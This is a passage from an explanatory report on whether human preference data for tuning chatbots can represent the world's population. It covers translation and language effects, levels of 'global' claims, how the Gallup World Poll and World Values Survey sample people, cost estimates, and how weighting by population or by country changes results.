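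The released dataset uses varied responses for this reason. But which values count as diverse still depends on a model, so a view it rarely produces may be missing from all four responses. Researchers can look for such gaps by letting raters say that no response suits them and describe what they wanted, as Meta's researchers did in the trial on Remesh.

### Translation

For the YouGov survey, professional translators put English prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers dropped a few prompts that would make little sense abroad, such as one about scoring well on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

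Even an accurate translation can change what raters are choosing between. English has one everyday word for "you", but French has the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, and Hindi has *tum* and *aap*. A translator has to pick one, which may make a friendly English answer overfamiliar or stiff. If French raters then reject the translation, researchers might wrongly conclude that French people dislike friendly chatbots.

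One common check is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into English without seeing the original. This catches changes in meaning but often misses changes in tone, since *tu* and *vous* both come back as "you". Researchers can also ask bilingual people to rate both versions for warmth, formality and clarity, then rewrite any response whose ratings differ. Meta's researchers describe the professional translation but no test of this kind.

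Such a test matters because wording could account for part of the 26-point gap between Americans and Indians in the share who chose Llama's default answer. All the Americans read the original English, while half the Indians read a Hindi translation.

Translating the responses doesn't remove every language barrier. The raters for the released dataset judged responses in their own language, but they had to read the instructions in English and explain their choices in English so that the vendor's staff could check them. This probably made it harder to recruit less educated people in Brazil, France, Italy and India. OpenAI's participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. Translated instructions and reviewers who spoke each language would make both requirements unnecessary.

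### Whether language changes people's answers

The same person may also judge a response differently in two languages. Someone who uses English at work and Hindi at home might want a brisk answer in English and a warmer one in Hindi.

None of these projects isolates this effect. PRISM, D3CODE and OpenAI's study showed participants responses in English. The YouGov survey used both English and Hindi in India, but participants chose their language. Those who chose English may be wealthier or more educated, so a difference between the two groups might not be due to language.

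D3CODE let participants mark comments they did not understand. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe marked about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People who had learned English as a second language are unlikely to have understood more American slang than Americans did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, particularly after claiming fluency in English to get into the study. If so, some of their ratings are guesses, and excluding the marked comments would not remove those guesses.

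Researchers could measure the effect of language by recruiting bilingual people and randomly assigning each to see responses in English or Hindi. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be 9.8 points. The study would usually need fewer people if each person judged some prompts in each language, because it would compare people with themselves. Neither design covers people who speak only Hindi, whose preferences may differ for reasons other than language.

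Live conversations are harder to compare across languages because models also respond differently in each one. Meta's researchers found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. When they asked a small Llama model for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, the English version stressed inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi one stressed free access and saving time. If Hindi and English speakers each chat with a model and rate its replies, they are rating different material. To compare their preferences, researchers need to show both groups the same responses in translation for at least part of the task.

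## Judging whether preference data can be globally representative

Researchers who collect ratings from many countries often call the result global. The word can refer to any of four claims, which this table lists from the least evidence needed to the most.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | People from many countries took part | Number of participants by country of residence |
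| Quota | The sample met its quotas within each listed country | Planned and actual numbers for each group in each country |
| Online | The results hold for those countries' internet users | Agreement with a random sample of internet users on some of the same comparisons |
| Worldwide | The results hold for the world's adults | Random selection that could reach nearly every adult, online or not, in enough countries to stand for the rest |

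PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, supports the breadth claim, but it comes close to the quota claim only in Britain and the United States. OpenAI's collective alignment study supports only the breadth claim, because OpenAI described no quotas. Global Dialogues adds quotas, but for regions. D3CODE goes a little further by also setting a minimum number of people for each country. The Community Alignment dataset comes close to the quota claim on age, gender and ethnicity, but only in its balanced subsets, which include 2,215 of its 3,603 raters. The separate YouGov survey meets the quota claim on more characteristics in the same five countries. The online claim requires testing ratings against a random sample, and none of these projects appears to have done so.

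*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows how the meaning of "representative" can vary within one paper. Meta's researchers call Community Alignment the "most representative" dataset of its kind, but avoid calling its balanced subsets representative because those are balanced on fewer characteristics than the YouGov samples.

The FII Institute (2025) is less careful. It ran an online survey with Ipsos in August and September 2025 and prints "66% of the Global Population" beside its totals of 32 countries and more than 60,000 respondents. The figure presumably counts everyone who lives in those countries, including people the survey could not reach, such as a Nigerian farmer without internet access.

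### The two surveys that come closest

The Gallup World Poll and the World Values Survey already try to describe the views of adults across most of the world. Gallup has run its poll since 2005. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) documents the 2025 round, which included ten minutes of safety questions for the foundation, a British charity. Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories. It interviewed people in person in 93 of them, by telephone in 46 and through a web survey in China. Gallup uses the telephone where at least 80% of the population has one or where telephone polling is customary.

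For in-person interviews, Gallup selects 100 to 125 small areas at random. The interviewer starts at an address a supervisor has chosen, turns right and tries every third household, making up to three attempts at each. A computer then picks one household member aged 15 or over at random. If that person refuses, the interviewer must move to another household rather than accept a willing relative. Translators put the 2025 questionnaire into more than 130 languages, and interviewers used 11 in India alone.

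Most countries supply about 1,000 interviews, and India and China just over 3,000 each. Because interviewers visit about ten households in each area, and neighbours tend to think alike, 1,000 interviews carry less information than 1,000 people drawn separately. The margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{D_w}\times\sqrt{1+(c-1)r}$$

Here $D_w$ is the loss of precision from weighting, $c$ is the number of interviews per area and $r$ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. In Nigeria $D_w$ was 2.15. If $r$ is 0.1, the value that Lloyd's Register Foundation uses as an illustration, the margin of error for an evenly split question is 6.3 points. The published figure of 4.5 points leaves out the correlation between neighbours' answers. On these assumptions, the 1,000 Nigerian interviews are about as precise as 245 from a simple random sample.

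Gallup's *World Poll Methodology* says the poll covers countries that are home to 98% of the world's adults, though Gallup gives 95% elsewhere. Both figures include people whom interviewers could not have reached. In 2025 the poll left out areas with about 30% of Ethiopia's population, 29% of Somalia's and 23% of Mali's, largely because of conflict or insecurity. It did no interviews in the Gaza Strip. It also excludes people in barracks, dormitories and other institutions. In Kuwait, Gallup interviewed people only in Arabic, Bengali, English and Hindi, so a Nepali worker who spoke none of these languages could not take part.

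Refusals and unanswered calls are the larger problem in rich countries. The median response rate was 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 4% in Australia and New Zealand, compared with 70% or more in most of sub-Saharan Africa. So random selection gives the least assurance of a typical sample in the countries where online panels are strongest.

China is the biggest exception to random selection. Gallup bought an opt-in sample there, set quotas on age, gender, region and education, and weighted it partly against its own earlier Chinese surveys. About a sixth of the world's people live in China, so a 6-point error in that sample would move a worldwide figure by about one point.

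The World Values Survey, an academic project, asks about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. Its interviewers mainly visit people at home, according to WVS Indonesia. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* reports more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions in the two projects' combined data for 2017 to 2022. National samples vary in size. The South Korean survey had a target of 1,200 people and left out Jeju Island, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. The Russian survey had a target of 1,800 and left out prisons, hospitals and military settlements, according to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia*.

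Methods have varied too. The rules for the first five rounds, in IHSN's survey catalogue, let some countries use quotas. Where the sample was fully random, interviewers could not replace people who refused.

These surveys are also slow. The seventh round of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and its final data include Indian interviews from 2023. The eighth began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*. Religious values may change little over such a period, but experience with chatbots changes much faster, as the rise in daily use among PRISM's returning participants showed. A preference survey on the same timetable would compare countries at very different stages of adoption.

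### Why preferences are harder to collect than opinions

A World Risk Poll interviewer needs a few seconds to ask whether someone is very worried, somewhat worried or not worried about the water they drink. Hearing two 50-word chatbot answers takes about 40 seconds, and hearing the prompt and choosing an answer might take another 30. At 70 seconds each, the 67 comparisons that the median Community Alignment rater made would take 78 minutes. That is longer than Gallup's whole interview, which takes about an hour in person and half an hour by telephone.

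Live conversations with a chatbot are also harder to standardise than survey questions. Gallup's interviewers have to follow the translated script exactly, and Gallup first tested its proposed new questions on 90 people in eight countries to check that they understood them as intended. Researchers can't do the same for replies that a chatbot writes during the conversation. Two neighbours who ask the same thing may get different replies, so their ratings don't show whether they disagree. Researchers can avoid this by preparing the responses in advance, but then they don't learn what people would have asked.

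Models also tend to write less well in languages with little training text. Gallup, for example, interviewed Senegalese people in French and Wolof. If two chatbot answers in Wolof are both full of mistakes, participants may choose the one they can follow, even if they dislike its advice. Human translators could correct the answers, but participants would then be comparing texts that the chatbot can't yet produce. Community Alignment mostly avoids this problem because its five languages are all widely used.

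Pollsters can't ask every question in every country. In seven countries, including Morocco, Niger and Saudi Arabia, Gallup dropped a question about whether the government cares about people's wellbeing. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it asked none of its five questions about discrimination. A study of chatbots would probably face the same limits on prompts about rulers or religion. Researchers could remove those prompts everywhere, which would keep countries comparable but might hide the strongest disagreements. If they removed them only where necessary, any "worldwide" result on those subjects would leave out the countries where the prompts were removed.

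### A feasible design and its cost

The University of Michigan's guidelines for multinational surveys recommend random samples of comparable populations in every country, drawn by whatever method works best there. A preference study could follow this advice with two linked samples in each country. A random sample would judge a small, fixed set of paired responses prepared in advance, either on a tablet with recordings or by telephone. A separate online sample, which could be smaller, would judge the same pairs and then hold the long conversations that supply most of the training data. Comparing the two samples' judgments would show how far, and in which direction, the online ratings are biased in that country.

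In ten minutes, the length of the World Risk Poll's section, a person could judge about eight pairs. If researchers gave each of 1,000 people in a country eight pairs drawn at random from a set of 40, about 200 people would judge each pair, and the margin of error would be at least 7 points. This could reveal a large error in the online data, such as the 14-point error in the earlier coverage example, but would miss many smaller ones. Any correction for topics the 40 pairs don't cover would also be partly guesswork.

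The best available cost figure for this kind of interviewing comes from Britain, where the Policy Institute at King's *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* reports a £1 million grant to run the next wave of the World Values Survey in 2026 with random selection. The main unknown is the number of interviews. The European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) sets a minimum of 1,200 for each half of a shared national sample, and the University of Michigan's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* gives a planned sample of 2,500. If the British sample is in this range, the grant comes to £400 to £830 per interview, including any design and analysis it pays for.

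The estimate below assumes:

- 50 countries, with the most populous ones certain to take part and the rest drawn at random, so that they can stand for countries left out.
- 1,000 random-sample interviews in each, at an average of £100 to £500. The higher figure fits the British grant. The lower one is a guess that allows for cheaper labour in many countries.
- 500 online participants in each, for 70 minutes at £9 an hour. They cost £14 each with Prolific's university fee, or £21 if other panels charge 50% more.
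- Translation, software and pilot studies that add 20% to the cost of interviewing.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 random-sample interviews | £5.0 million | £25.0 million |
| 25,000 online participants | £0.35 million | £0.53 million |
| Translation, software and pilots | £1.0 million | £5.0 million |
| **Total** | **£6.4 million** | **£30.5 million** |

On the same assumptions, covering all 140 countries in the 2025 World Poll would cost about £18 million to £85 million. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the price per interview, so a team planning such a study should get quotes from survey companies in several countries before deciding how large to make it.

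Buying ten minutes of an existing survey's hour-long interview could be far cheaper. If the price were proportional to time, those ten minutes would cost £0.8 million to £4.2 million across the 50 countries, though the polling company might charge more for showing recordings on a tablet.

### Whether to aim for the world's average

The World Poll is a good precedent for people who think worldwide preference data are achievable. In 93 countries, Gallup already sends interviewers into homes that no online panel reaches, to ask people about subjects as varied as food and wildfires. Asking them to make a few dozen comparisons between short answers would be harder, but not impossible. The cost would be large for a university but modest for a company that sells one chatbot around the world. This argument is convincing for a fixed set of questions, but not for a training dataset of several hundred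 thousand live exchanges, which no random sample of this size could supply.

A more cautious position is to keep using online panels but claim less for them. Many decisions don't require a global average. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may need only evidence that most kinds of user prefer the new one. Even Gallup relied on an opt-in panel in China, and it warns readers not to treat the uncertainty there as an ordinary margin of error. But "internet users in 30 countries" is too broad a description of an untested panel, because panel members differ from other people online. Without a random sample for comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that the sample met its quotas.

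A third objection is that a sample proportional to world population is the wrong aim, even with unlimited money. In such a sample of 3,000 people, about 1,000 would live in China or India, and a country of 18 million people, such as Senegal, would get six or seven places. Small groups that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt most, such as speakers of a minority language who rely on it for medical advice, might get none.

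Researchers can avoid having too few respondents from some countries by interviewing similar numbers in most countries and weighting the countries afterwards. The World Risk Poll does this, weighting each country by its population aged 15 and over.

Weighting the data can't settle who should prevail when countries disagree. Suppose 80% of people in China and India prefer a direct answer, but only 35% in each of the other 138 countries do. China and India have about 35% of the world's people, so 51% of people worldwide prefer the direct answer. If every country counts equally, the figure is 36%. With the tuning penalty of 0.1 from the earlier examples, a chatbot that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the direct one 57% of the time if tuned with population weights and less than 1% of the time with equal country weights.

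Weighting people equally has democratic appeal, but it lets a bare majority, concentrated in two countries, set a chatbot's behaviour for people in 138 others who mostly want something else. Weighting countries equally would give an Icelander thousands of times the influence of an Indian. Developers should publish results under both rules. Where the results conflict, they could let the chatbot's behaviour vary instead of imposing one answer.

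### Alternatives to one worldwide sample

Separate national samples make that variation possible. A developer with 1,000 well-chosen people in each country can set a default for each country without needing a worldwide average. But national defaults may please only part of each country. In the YouGov survey for Community Alignment, people differed much more within countries than between them, at least on everyday requests. Settings that individual users can change might therefore please more people than separate national defaults.

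Researchers can oversample groups that are too small to measure well in a national sample. If a group makes up 1% of a country, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten members, and estimates for the group will have a margin of error of 31 points. Recruiting another 290 members reduces it to less than 6. Researchers can then weight the group back down to 1% for the national figure, whose precision hardly changes. The difficulty is deciding which groups should be oversampled and finding their members without relying on whoever is easiest to recruit.

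Citizens' assemblies replace quick ratings with discussion. Organisers choose members by lottery, often around 100 people, and balance the group on traits such as age and education. Members hear evidence, question experts and agree on recommendations over several days. This format suits questions such as when a chatbot should report a user to the police, because members can learn about the consequences before deciding. Members who have never used a chatbot can also try one first.

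An assembly is a poor way to measure how many people hold a view. Even a perfectly random group of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, most people invited may decline, and members who have spent days studying AI no longer think like the public they came from. An assembly for the whole world would also leave most countries without a member. Its recommendations would be more useful if researchers then asked national samples of people who had not attended whether they accepted them.

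### A checklist for reading a dataset's claim

Small details can change whom a sample describes. Ipsos' *Methodology*, for instance, reports a 2025 online survey of 33,083 adults in 43 countries, but nobody over 74 was eligible in any country. Readers can ask the following questions of any preference dataset, and should assume the weaker claim about whom it represents when its documentation doesn't answer them.

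| Detail | What to ask | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom should the results describe, and between what ages? | Ipsos' survey can't describe people over 74 |
| Frame | Where did participants come from in each country? | Everyone in PRISM's African pool lived in South Africa |
| Dates | When did people answer, and which models did they rate? | Interviews for one World Values Survey round span more than five years |
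| Languages | In what languages did people read the instructions, read the responses and reply? | Community Alignment's raters needed English to follow the instructions |
| Quotas | Which traits did they cover, in each country or only each region, and how many places went unfilled? | One country can fill most of a region's places |
| Exclusions | Which areas were out of reach, and whose answers did researchers remove? | The 2025 World Poll missed areas with about 30% of Ethiopians |
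| Benchmarks | Did researchers check the answers against outside figures that were not also quotas? | Prolific samples matched on age and sex still had too many people keen on AI |
| Weights | Does each person, each rating or each country count equally? | The same preferences gave 51% or 36% support in the example above |
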